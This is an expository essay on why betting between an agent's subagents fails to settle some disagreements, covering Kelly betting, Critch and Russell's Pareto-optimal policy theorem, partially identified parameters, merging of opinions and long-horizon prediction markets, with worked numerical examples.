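# Disagreements Between Subagents That Betting Never Settles

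## How does betting move influence from one subagent to another?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and aims, such as a person, a firm, a government or a machine. The textbook agent assigns a single probability to each event it is unsure about, but many real agents don't seem to. Someone thinking of buying a house near the coast may have one line of reasoning on which serious flooding is likely, another on which it is very unlikely, and no good grounds for rejecting either. One way to model such an agent is as a group of subagents. Each subagent is a part of the agent with its own prior (the probabilities it starts with, before any observation) and its own weight (its share of influence over what the agent does). The weights add up to 1.

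The model changes the subagents' weights by having them bet influence with one another. Each subagent bets according to its credences, which are its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A bet settles when the agent observes the outcome. Weight then moves to the subagent that gave that outcome the higher probability, which gives it more say in the next decision. After enough bets, the subagents that predict well control the agent, without anyone having to decide at the start which of them to trust.

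All of this depends on bets settling, and many disagreements never settle. How much harm this does depends on exactly how a settled bet changes the weights.

### Stakes, prices and new weights

Staking everything on a favourable bet maximises expected profit, but a bettor who does this over a long run of such bets goes broke with probability approaching 1. Staking a small fixed sum each time avoids ruin but gives up compound growth. Under the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, the bettor takes a middle course and stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximises its long-run growth rate.

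Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone in a market follows this rule. Their setting is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay 1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Putting subagents in place of traders, and weight in place of wealth, leaves the algebra as it was. Suppose the contract's price is m and a subagent's credence in the event is p. The Kelly rule then gives these stakes:

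- if p is above m, stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of one's weight on the event;
- if p is below m, stake the fraction (m − p)/m against it;
- if p equals m, stake nothing.

The price has to settle where the bets for and against match. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this happens at exactly one place, the average of the credences with each counted in proportion to its owner's weight. That makes the price a natural candidate for the credence of the agent as a whole. (Averaging the subagents' entire priors in this way gives the mixture prior, which is again one sharp prior, with a single number for each event.)

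Two subagents, A and B, each have weight 1/2. A has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and B has credence 0.4, so the price is 0.6. A stakes (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1/2 of its weight, which is 1/4 of the total influence. B stakes (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1/3 of its weight, which is 1/6 of the total. The pot is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. If it rains, A adds the pot to the 1/4 it held back and has 2/3, leaving B with 1/3. If it doesn't rain, B adds the pot to the 1/3 it held back and has 3/4, leaving A with 1/4.

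A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. If the event happens, each subagent's new weight is its old weight × p/m. If it doesn't, the new weight is the old weight × (1 − p)/(1 − m). On a dry day, B's new weight is 1/2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3/4. B gains more from a dry day than A gains from a wet one because the price implied that rain was more likely, so a correct bet on a dry day earns more.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, if we read each weight as the probability that the subagent's forecasts are the correct ones. After rain, Bayes' rule multiplies subagent A's old weight by the probability A gave to rain, then divides by the overall probability of rain. That overall probability is the weighted average of the credences, which is the price. The stakes and payouts therefore carry out a Bayesian update over subagents, even if no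 subagent knows Bayes' rule.

It helps to write the update as a ratio, because the price then drops out:

(new weight of A)/(new weight of B) = (old weight of A)/(old weight of B) × (probability A gave to what happened)/(probability B gave to what happened)

If A has credence 0.8 in rain and B has 0.4, rain multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.8/0.4, so equal weights become 2 to 1. A dry day multiplies it by 0.2/0.6, so equal weights become 1 to 3. Other subagents don't affect this ratio. If a third subagent, C, also has credence 0.4 and all three start at 1/3, rain raises A to 1/2 and lowers B and C to 1/4 each, so B and C lose influence to A but remain equal to each other.

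Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated this process. They gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and fixed credences chosen at random between 0 and 1, then had them bet repeatedly on an event whose true probability was 0.5. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, wealth was concentrated among bettors with credences near 2/3, and its distribution almost perfectly matched the one a Bayesian starting from complete ignorance would hold after the same 15 rounds. Since each bettor's credence was fixed, the price moved only because wealth moved between bettors.

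They also prove a limit on how badly the group can do. A forecast's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Summed over all scored forecasts, the group's log loss can exceed that of any single bettor by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share. With 100 equal subagents the limit is ln 100, about 4.6, however many bets they have settled, and it holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. This follows because a bettor who outpredicts the group gains share exponentially in the difference between their total losses, and no share can exceed 1. But a question that never settles adds no loss to the total, so the group's forecast on it could be arbitrarily wrong without violating the limit.

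The match with Bayes' rule also depends on the size of the stakes. Many gamblers find the full Kelly stake too volatile and bet a fixed fraction of it. These cautious bets still move weight in the right direction, but by less. If A and B each bet half the Kelly amount, the price is still 0.6, but rain raises A's share only to 7/12 instead of 2/3. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, and after 150 rounds wealth was much more evenly spread than it would have been under Bayes' rule. Some of the disagreement that survives in a real betting pool may therefore come from cautious stakes, even when settlement works properly.

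Influence can move to a degree before a bet settles. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) describes two forecasters with $50 each who give the home team in a basketball game chances of 80% and 50%. They trade at a price of 65%, with $21.43 staked. After the first quarter, the more optimistic forecaster comes down to 50%. The price falls to 50% as well, which leaves the optimist's holdings worth about $45. Beuoy reads this as a shift in credibility from 50–50 to 45–55, with three quarters of the game still to play. Because the two now agree, they can close out their bet, and the final score no longer affects it. Revaluing a bet at the current price can therefore shift some influence before settlement, but only if the price moves, and here it moved because a forecaster revised an estimate during the game. Two subagents with no relevant evidence to observe have no reason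 to revise their estimates, so the price between them and the value of their holdings stay the same.

### The same rule without the money

Treating influence like wealth is somewhat doubtful. Kelly stakes suit a bettor who values wealth logarithmically, and it is hard to see why a subagent would value influence that way. A little more influence usually changes no decision, but at some tipping point it changes the decision completely. A self-interested subagent would therefore be indifferent to most small bets and care a lot about a few.

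Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derived the same rule from a different setup, without assuming anything about stakes. Two parties are about to build a machine that will act for both of them. They have different aims, expressed as utility functions, and different beliefs about how the world works. Before the machine starts, they choose its policy, a plan that specifies what it will do after every possible history of observations. They want the policy to be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy gives one party more expected utility, by that party's own beliefs, without giving the other less.

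Critch and Russell prove that a policy has this property exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the machine takes the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here E₁ is the action's expected utility to the first party, according to its own beliefs. P₁ is the probability the first party gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions the machine has taken. E₂ and P₂ are the same for the second party. Each new observation therefore multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave it. This is the Kelly update, apart from rescaling the weights to add to 1.

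The theorem holds because a Pareto-optimal policy for two parties is also optimal for a single imaginary decision-maker who believes that a hidden coin, biased according to w₁ and w₂, has decided whose picture of the world is true and whose aims count. The decision-maker never sees the coin and can learn how it landed only from observations that one party thought more likely than the other did. It should therefore update its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule.

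Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake that Alice and Bob will soon receive. A robot will either split it between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30, regardless of its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20 for certain. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this plan before the cake arrives, although one of them will get none.

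The weights alone produce the plan. If they start equal and the cake turns out to be red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, the same weights would favour splitting. No fixed weights can do as well. A robot that gives Alice's interests less than a third of the weight gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds it always splits the cake, and above two thirds it always gives Alice all of it. At exactly a third or two thirds, one of them still expects at most 20. The implicit bet on colour is worth 7 units to each of them, and they can both get that gain only if the weights shift.

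*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an earlier version of the theorem and describes a Pareto-optimal policy as a device for settling bets. A policy isn't yet optimal if both parties would welcome another bet that it could settle. This also answers the worry about self-interested subagents. The weights shift because the parties would jointly choose a plan that shifts them before they know how the bets turn out, so no subagent needs to have logarithmic utility.

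Critch adds that the process resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but has a different meaning, because when a subagent predicts well, its aims count for more, as do its beliefs. When subagents want the same things and disagree only about facts, this difference disappears, and the sum above is just expected utility under the mixture prior.

The theorem assumes, as does everything that follows, that the parties know each other's priors and still disagree after learning what they can from them. This is a strong assumption about two nations and a milder one about parts of a single agent. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves the first party and ignores the second is Pareto-optimal too. Someone has to choose the weights, and the usual reassurance is that observations will soon correct a poor choice.

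### When weight stays where it is

Observations change the relative weights of two subagents, A and B, only if the subagents expected different observations. Observations enter the ratio formula through a single factor, the probability A gave them divided by the probability B gave them. If these probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the relative weights stay the same, however long the agent goes on observing.

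Critch and Russell use this fact for parties who agree about everything in the environment. The parties' weights never move, and the theorem then reduces to an older result by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a fixed weighted sum of utilities is enough. But the weights also stay fixed if the parties agree only about what the agent will in fact observe. Two subagents can give the same forecast for every measurement anyone will ever take and still assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a claim that no measurement bears on. Their starting weights then never change, even if someone picked them for no better reason than symmetry.

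Betting also moves influence very slowly between subagents that nearly agree. Suppose A has credence 0.51 and B has credence 0.50 in an event that may occur each day, and A is right. Each occurrence multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.02, and each non-occurrence multiplies it by 0.98, so the changes nearly cancel. Starting from equal weights, A takes about 11,500 days on average, more than thirty years, to build a ten-to-one lead.

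In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied whether markets drive out people with wrong beliefs. They found that when markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every contingency, only patience and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. All else equal, the market favours people who learn by Bayes' rule from a prior that does not rule out the truth. With incomplete markets this can fail, and people's tastes can help decide who keeps their wealth. A group of subagents with some bets that never settle resembles an incomplete market, because there are contingencies on which they cannot effectively trade. The long-run argument for trusting the subagents that keep their influence therefore no longer holds.

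### Four ways settlement fails

Some questions have answers that nobody ever observes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, note that prediction markets suit claims whose truth will be known at some fixed time, and cannot be applied directly to other claims. In practice, people bet on a related question instead. For instance, a market on an unproved mathematical statement often ends up being about whether anyone will prove it, so someone who bets on a true statement can lose.

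Some questions do get answered, but too late to help the agent decide. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, which its forecasters will not live to find out. Here the two subagents do expect different observations, so betting will eventually move weight between them. But the agent has to make decisions about vaccines and laboratories now, using its current weights.

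Betting can't usefully reward a subagent for correctly predicting the agent's destruction. Suppose A thinks a disaster that would destroy the agent is quite likely, and B thinks it is very unlikely. Each uneventful year moves a little influence from A to B. If the disaster comes, the formula awards A a large gain, but there is no longer an agent for A to influence. The closest discussion in the forecasting literature concerns a milder problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls its subject "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback". Slow feedback would eventually reach both sides, whereas the feedback that would vindicate A never reaches anyone.

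The last failure concerns actions the agent doesn't take. A bet on what would happen if the agent did something is usually called off, and the stakes returned, if the agent doesn't do it. Some economists have proposed decision markets, which run a separate market for each available action and use the prices to choose among them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that such schemes need every action to have some chance of being chosen, including the ones that look bad. Critch and Russell's theorem has the same limitation, since its probabilities are all conditional on the actions the machine actually took. If A thinks a bridge would hold, B thinks it would collapse, and the agent never crosses, their disagreement about the bridge doesn't change their weights. The agent may be staying off the bridge because of B's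 weight, which no bet about the bridge can then reduce.

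## What happens when no observation could bear on the question?

A hospital has to decide whether to give a new drug to patients over 75. A large trial will measure φ (phi), the average number of months of life the drug adds for patients under 75. The average for patients over 75 is θ (theta). Nobody will ever run a trial in the older group, and without untreated patients for comparison, nobody can tell how much life the drug added. Everyone at the hospital accepts that age changes the drug's average effect by at most b = 1 month, so θ lies between φ − 1 and φ + 1. A bigger trial can estimate φ more precisely, but even knowing φ exactly would leave a two-month range for θ.

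Econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economics, call a quantity like θ partially identified, or set-identified. The range of values that unlimited data would leave open is its identified set. According to Kline and Tamer (2016), this set captures all the information about θ that the data contain. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, gives a simpler example involving rounding. If someone records only the whole-number part of each measurement and the records average 70.3, the true average could be anywhere from 70.3 to 71.3. Taking more measurements and recording them the same way won't narrow that range.

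### The part of a prior that data can't change

A subagent's prior over the two numbers splits into p(φ), its beliefs about φ, and p(θ | φ), its beliefs about what θ would be for each possible value of φ. The trial results depend only on φ. Once φ is fixed, any given set of results is equally likely whatever θ is, so p(data | θ, φ) = p(data | φ). Bayes' rule, with φ held fixed, then gives

p(θ | φ, data) = p(θ | φ) × p(data | θ, φ)/p(data | φ) = p(θ | φ)

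The fraction equals 1 for every possible data set, so the trial leaves p(θ | φ) unchanged. In *Inference and decision for set identified parameters*, Kitagawa (2011) calls p(φ) the revisable part of prior knowledge and p(θ | φ) the unrevisable part. The trial can still change what a subagent expects θ to be, but only by changing its beliefs about φ.

Suppose the hospital has two subagents. A expects θ to be φ + 0.5, perhaps because older patients have more to gain, and B expects it to be φ − 0.5, perhaps because older patients tolerate the drug less well. Both expect φ to be 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Before the trial, A therefore expects older patients to gain 2.5 months and B expects 1.5. The trial grows without limit and shows that φ is 3. A now expects 3.5 months and B expects 2.5. Both estimates have risen by one month, so they still differ by one month.

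Their weights haven't moved either. Each subagent's forecast of the trial results depends only on its p(φ), and both have the same p(φ), so their forecasts were identical. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) calls two values of a parameter observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all data. The term extends naturally to priors, and A's and B's are observationally equivalent.

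If the subagents also disagree about φ, the trial does shift weight between them, and this changes their combined opinion about θ − φ even though the trial included nobody over 75. Suppose B had expected φ to be 3 all along, while A expected 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. As the trial grows, the ratio of A's weight to B's approaches the ratio of the probability densities they gave to the true value, which is about 0.61 to 1. Weights that started equal settle at 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, and the weighted average of their opinions about θ − φ moves from 0 to about −0.12. B's opinion about older patients gains influence because B was right about younger ones. That seems fair if skill at one question carries over to the other, but the trial can't show whether it does.

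### Where beliefs end up with unlimited data

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed how the unrevisable part affects two common summaries of a statistical result, Bayesian credible sets and frequentist confidence sets. A credible set contains, say, 95% of a person's probability after seeing the data. A confidence set comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies, wherever that value lies. The two nearly coincide in ordinary problems with plenty of data, but Moon and Schorfheide prove that they differ for partially identified quantities. The tightest credible sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend a little beyond its edges.

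In the drug example, a subagent might start out thinking that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between φ − 1 and φ + 1. With unlimited data, its 95% interval covers 1.9 of the 2 months, though no evidence counts against the values left out. More opinionated subagents leave out more. A might be 95% sure that θ is between φ + 0.25 and φ + 0.75, and B might be 95% sure that it is between φ − 0.75 and φ − 0.25. These intervals don't overlap, yet no amount of trial data would count against either one.

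Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, removed this dependence on one person's prior. They keep a single p(φ) but combine it with every p(θ | φ) that is consistent with the identified set, which amounts to consulting every subagent that could sit on the panel. They prove that, as data accumulate, the range of these subagents' expectations converges to the identified set, with any gaps filled in. Once the trial has fixed φ at 3, that range runs from 2 to 4 months, and A's expectation of 3.5 and B's of 2.5 are both well inside it.

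The same method gives the lowest and highest probability that any subagent on this panel could assign to a claim. Suppose the drug's side effects are as bad for a patient as losing 3 months of life, so the hospital wants to know whether θ is above 3. The lowest probability is the chance that the whole identified set lies above 3, which requires φ to be above 4. The highest is the chance that any part of the set lies above 3, which requires φ to be above 2. Before the trial, these probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.5. After it, with φ known to be 3, they are 0 and 1, so the subagents could disagree more about whether to prescribe the drug than they could before. If the trial had shown φ to be 5, every value in the set, from 4 to 6, would have been above 3, and all the subagents would have agreed to prescribe. Subagents can therefore keep disagreeing about θ and still agree on the decision,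 provided that the whole identified set falls on one side of the point where the decision changes.

All of this assumes the one-month limit. The trial supports that limit no better than it supports A's extra half-month, and a subagent that thought a three-month difference was possible would have a much wider identified set. Agreement about b has to come from something other than the trial.

The problem is a practical one in macroeconomics. Economists often estimate how a change in interest rates affects output using a model that assumes only the direction of some effects, and many different answers then fit the data equally well. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, argue that such studies should report the results from a set of priors next to the usual result from one. (An agent can also base its decisions on the whole set, for instance by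 minimising the worst expected loss.)

### A belief can move without being tested

A subagent's belief can change in response to data that didn't test it, so comparing beliefs before and after the data isn't a reliable way to find the unrevisable ones. Poirier (1998) explains why in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. If a prior ties θ to φ, data about φ will change the subagent's overall belief about θ. For example, A's estimate for older patients rose from 2.5 months to 3.5, though the trial included no older patients. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", as Poirier puts it, because the data always leave the probabilities of some quantities unchanged. The difference θ − φ is one of them here, as long as the subagent's beliefs about it don't depend on φ.

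In the extreme case of such a tie, a subagent that was sure from the start that θ = φ + 0.5 would finish a large trial sure of θ as well. Florens and Simoni call this kind of learning "completely artificial" in models with a fixed number of unknowns, because it requires a prior that leaves no doubt about what the data can't reveal. They found less artificial cases in some models of how individuals differ, where a Bayesian can learn a number that governs the variation because it can be calculated exactly from quantities the data reveal. That learning still depends on accepting the assumed link between the number and the individuals, and two subagents that assume different links may draw different conclusions.

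Ties between what can be observed and what can't may even produce a new disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a coin in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Let G be a claim that, for present purposes, nobody can check. A gives it probability 0.1 and B gives it 0.9. Both think the coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Say the coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. A and B both give a match probability 1/2. The coin then lands heads, so it matches G only if G is true. A's probability for a match falls to 0.1, and B's rises to 0.9. Neither has made a mistake, and no weight moves between them, because both gave heads the same chance. The new disagreement comes from the one they already had about G.

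Giacomini and colleagues suggest a better check, seeing how much a conclusion changes when the prior changes. For subagents, that means comparing them with one another after the data are in. The remaining one-month gap between A and B is a warning sign, whereas the one-month rise in each of their estimates looks like learning.

### What merging of opinions covers

Shared evidence might eventually close such gaps, and a well-known reason to hope so is the theorem about the "merging of opinions" that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. In Nielsen and Stewart's version, two Bayesians with different priors watch the same endless stream of evidence. The main condition is that the second gives positive probability to every event to which the first does. The first then gives probability 1 to their opinions merging, which means that the largest difference between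 their probabilities, across all events, shrinks towards zero. If the condition also holds with the roles reversed, both expect to merge.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the optimist 0.89. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are 0.64 and 0.65. Merging is a stricter standard because it compares their probabilities for every event in the entire future sequence. The largest difference between those probabilities has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The merging theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neither of them gave a bias of exactly 65% a positive probability, but another standard result covers that case. Merging can also be slow. In 80 further simulations, with coins drawn from the sceptic's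 prior, the largest difference still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses.

The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far, which also determines how weight moves between subagents. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio approaches a finite limit above zero, and as it does, the two people's forecasts of all future data converge. For the coin above, the limit is about 76 to 1 in the optimist's favour. If the sceptic and the optimist were subagents with equal starting weights, the sceptic would end up with about 1/77 of the influence permanently. The sceptic would have the same share on every other question, including any unobservable ones on which it happened to be right.

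Applying the theorem to the mixture prior gives a stronger result about betting. The mixture never rules out anything that a subagent considers possible, so the theorem's condition always holds between the two. With two subagents, the gap between A's probability for an event and the mixture's equals B's weight times the gap between A's probability and B's. A is certain that this product will go to zero, so A must expect either that B will lose its weight or that B will come to agree with A. QuantEcon's lecture includes a pair who never agree, because one is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that the figure is 75%. Betting would still settle their disagreement. If the true figure is 75%, the first soon loses almost all its weight.

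Betting deals with disagreements about observable events if it can go on for long enough. But the theorem covers only events that the evidence would eventually settle. Nielsen and Stewart explicitly assume that the evidence is "complete" in this sense. The evidence would never settle whether θ is above 3. A and B can agree perfectly about the results of every trial that anyone will ever run and still have their one-month gap.

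Nielsen and Stewart also doubt that rationality requires the theorem's condition, and they point out that a person who is certain opinions will merge is certain only according to their own prior. These reservations matter little for the hospital, because A and B satisfy the condition for everything they can observe and this does not resolve their disagreement.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a small amount of uncertainty can let people agree about observations but still disagree about what matters. In their model, two people watch a long series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. If they know how often each signal appears in each state, they eventually agree on the state. Acemoglu and colleagues make them slightly unsure of these frequencies, which is often realistic. For example, traces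 of nuclear material at three sites suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces at every site in the country suggest a faulty detector.

The two people still come to agree about the frequency of future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies, but they may still disagree about the state. Suppose both initially consider the two states equally likely, and one of the signals turns out to appear 70% of the time. If one person thought this frequency nine times as likely in the first state as in the second, and the other thought the reverse, they finish with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first state. Further signals can't bring them closer, because both already know the frequency.

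Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however the original model is set up, some vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals makes both people almost sure that their beliefs will end up far apart. Each is almost sure of learning the truth, and can be almost sure that the other won't. In their main example, agreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off very quickly, as it does in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off more slowly. They also prove that the two people's beliefs can stay close together for a long time before separating, so subagents that have agreed for years may still come to disagree.

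### Is there anything to disagree about?

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who did much to develop the subjective theory of probability, defined a person's probability for an event by the bets that person would accept on it. He required the event to be verifiable, so that the two sides of a bet could establish who had won. This suggests a quick way to dismiss the problem. If no observation could ever settle a bet about θ, then a "credence" about θ has no content. On this view, A and B aren't really disagreeing, and their weights don't change because neither could win or lose a bet about θ.

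Some disagreements do deserve this treatment. In a basic example that Jiang takes from Poirier, each measurement has an average equal to the true value plus the instrument's bias, and the data reveal only the sum. If the agent just wants to predict the next reading, it makes no difference how A and B divide the sum between the two. The point holds for any agent that cares only about what it will observe. The expected utility of its actions then depends only on the probabilities of observations. If two subagents agree on those probabilities for every available action, they will make the same choices, whatever else they believe. (Agreeing only about the results of actions the agent actually takes would not be enough.)

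Unlike such an agent, the hospital wants its older patients to live longer whether or not anyone can measure the difference, so the disagreement matters even if nobody ever finds out who was right. If φ is known to be 3 and the side effects are as bad as losing 3 months, A would prescribe the drug and B wouldn't. If A has 60% of the weight, the hospital expects a gain of 3.1 months and prescribes. If A has 40%, it expects 2.9 and doesn't. Whether patients over 75 get the drug therefore depends on starting weights that no trial in younger patients will ever correct.

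Statisticians already allow for this. Florens and Simoni list several reasons for keeping a parameter in a model when the data can't identify it, and one is that the loss from a decision may depend on it. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about economists who are judging a policy. These economists care about the policy's effect, and agreeing on how often other researchers will find an effect is no substitute for agreeing on the effect itself. This support is only partial, though, because another of their examples is the dividend on an asset, which investors eventually see, while the hospital never observes the answer to its question.

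A defender of de Finetti could reply that prescribing the drug is already a bet on θ, because patients risk side effects for a possible benefit, even if nobody can measure that benefit. This seems right, but it means giving up the objection. A's credence now has content because it affects what A would choose, whether or not the bet is ever settled. It is much harder to see why someone would need verifiable events to have an opinion than why a bookmaker would need them to settle a bet.

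Still, A's willingness to prescribe doesn't reveal A's reasons. A may expect the drug to give older patients 3.5 extra months. Or A may expect 2.5 months, as B does, but value each month of an older patient's life 1.4 times as highly as B does. A bet on θ for a separate stake would distinguish these if it could be settled. Because it can't, a disagreement about facts can look exactly like a disagreement about values. In Critch and Russell's formula, when the weights never change, A's beliefs about θ affect the agent's choice only through the expected utility A assigns to each action, and a difference in A's values could have the same effect.

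## Can a bet on the distant future settle in time to matter?

Nora and Sam disagree about whether the sea at their city's harbour will be at least a metre higher T years from now. Nora's credence that it will is p, and Sam's is q, which is lower. They agree to bet at a price m, so Nora pays m and Sam pays 1 − m. A bookmaker holds the pot of 1 for T years, then gives it to the winner. The pot earns nothing, whereas a safe investment would grow at a rate r each year.

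Betting beats the safe investment for Nora only if her expected winnings exceed what her stake would have grown to, and the same goes for Sam:

p > m(1 + r)^T

1 − q > (1 − m)(1 + r)^T

Adding the two conditions gives

p − q > (1 + r)^T − 1

This test doesn't depend on the price, so agreeing on a different price can't save a bet that fails it. Over one year at 5%, a gap just above 0.05 is enough. Over ten years the gap must exceed 0.63, so someone who is 80% sure can bet only with someone who is less than 17% sure. Beyond about 14 years the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Even if Nora is certain that the sea will rise that far within 15 years and Sam is certain that it won't, they have no reason to bet. At even odds each would stake 0.50 for a prize of 1, but a safe investment would turn that 0.50 into 1.04 over the same period.

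Page and Clemen (2013) derive the same gap for a market with price m in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* If traders discount the payoff by a factor b, here (1 + r)^T, then nobody with a credence between 1 − (1 − m)b and mb will trade, a band b − 1 wide. With b = 1.1 and a price of 0.90, the band runs from 0.89 to 0.99, so a buyer must be more than 99% sure of the event, while a seller need only be less than 89% sure. When an event is likely, buyers drop out faster than sellers, and the price tends to fall below the event's probability. The opposite happens for unlikely events. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets. Prices were fairly accurate when settlement was near and noticeably biased when it was far off.

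On Polymarket, a large blockchain exchange, people could bet on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the contract for "no" traded at around $0.96. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a buyer at that price would make about 4.2% but have to tie up the money for most of the year, so the missing four cents needn't reflect any doubt. They estimated the discount for delay from contracts that stayed close to certain, then used it to correct prices. Among contracts priced at 0.90 or more, the gap between price and actual success rate grows the further away settlement is. The correction removed 48% to 88% of that growth, depending on how they estimated the discount. Some of what they count as discount may be leftover doubt, which would make their estimates too high.

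### Paying interest on the stakes

The obvious solution is to let the pot earn a return. If it earns i a year for the winner, the required gap falls to ((1 + r)/(1 + i))^T − 1, which is zero when i equals r. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler proposed that market operators invest the money they hold in a diversified portfolio. Exchanges have since begun paying interest at rates closer to that of a savings account. In early December 2026, the American exchange Kalshi was offering 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions. The table shows the gap two bettors need if they could earn 5% elsewhere.

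| Years to settlement | Pot earns nothing | Pot earns 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 20 | impossible | 0.33 |
| 50 | impossible | impossible |

These figures are slightly idealised because Kalshi pays interest on a position's current market value. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) gives the example of a trader who spends $500 on contracts, sees their price promptly halve, and then earns interest on only $250.

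Nobody yet knows how well interest works in real markets. Kalshi introduced it in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for Maresca to measure its effect on long-dated markets. Maresca instead simulated 400 markets on events whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The language model GPT-5.2 played the ten traders in each market. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, far less than the about 6 points that an extension of Antweiler's model predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the added error and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%. Language models may not trade as people do, so the direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

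Polymarket pays interest only on selected markets. In March 2026 it listed thirteen, none about anything later than the 2028 US presidential election. Gebele and Matthes suspect that selective payments could backfire, because a trader who holds both sides of an eligible market earns 4% at little risk and may then demand a better return from other markets. They don't yet see this clearly in the data. In any case, a market that settles in two or three years is a poor guide to how people would price a fifty-year question.

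### Subagents don't need a deposit

Bookmakers hold stakes because losers might not pay. Under the policy that Critch and Russell describe, the agent enforces the bets, so the subagents don't have to deposit anything. Subagents A and B bet future weight against future weight. Each keeps its full weight and uses it in every decision until the outcome arrives, so the bet ties up no capital.

Impatience doesn't prevent the bet either. Suppose A cares a tenth as much about influence in fifty years as about influence today. Its possible gain and possible loss then shrink by the same factor, so a bet that was worth taking is still worth taking, and any difference in credence is enough for a trade. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes a related point about proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters so that honest reporting is their best strategy.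 If there is only a small chance that anyone will check a forecast, all the expected rewards shrink by the same factor and honesty is still best.

The arrangement depends on the agent keeping its promises. Critch and Russell observe that the parties to a contract must remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets have settled. When two countries share a machine, there is a real danger that one will break the deal, since either could abandon the machine. The danger seems smaller for subagents if they can act only through their weight.

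### The weight arrives after the decision

Now suppose the city is the agent, and A and B are its subagents. It must decide this year whether to build a sea wall, because housing will soon cover the land where the wall would go. In today's money, the wall costs $55 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the sea rises by a metre within fifty years. Building is worthwhile if the city's credence in such a rise is above 0.55. A's credence is 0.60 and B's is 0.35. With equal weights the average is 0.475, so the city doesn't build.

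Fifty years later, the sea has risen by a metre. A's weight goes up from 0.50 to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.35) = 0.63. The bet has settled correctly, with no cost of capital, but too late to affect the decision about the wall. Tetlock and co-authors have the same worry about policy questions that take decades to resolve: "By then we may have dallied too long."

A better-designed bet wouldn't have helped, because an action can depend only on what the agent has observed by the time it acts. In the year of the decision, the city has observed nothing that bears on the disagreement, so the starting weights determine the decision. A could offer B some later influence in exchange for the wall, but a Pareto-optimal policy already includes every trade of this kind that both would accept.

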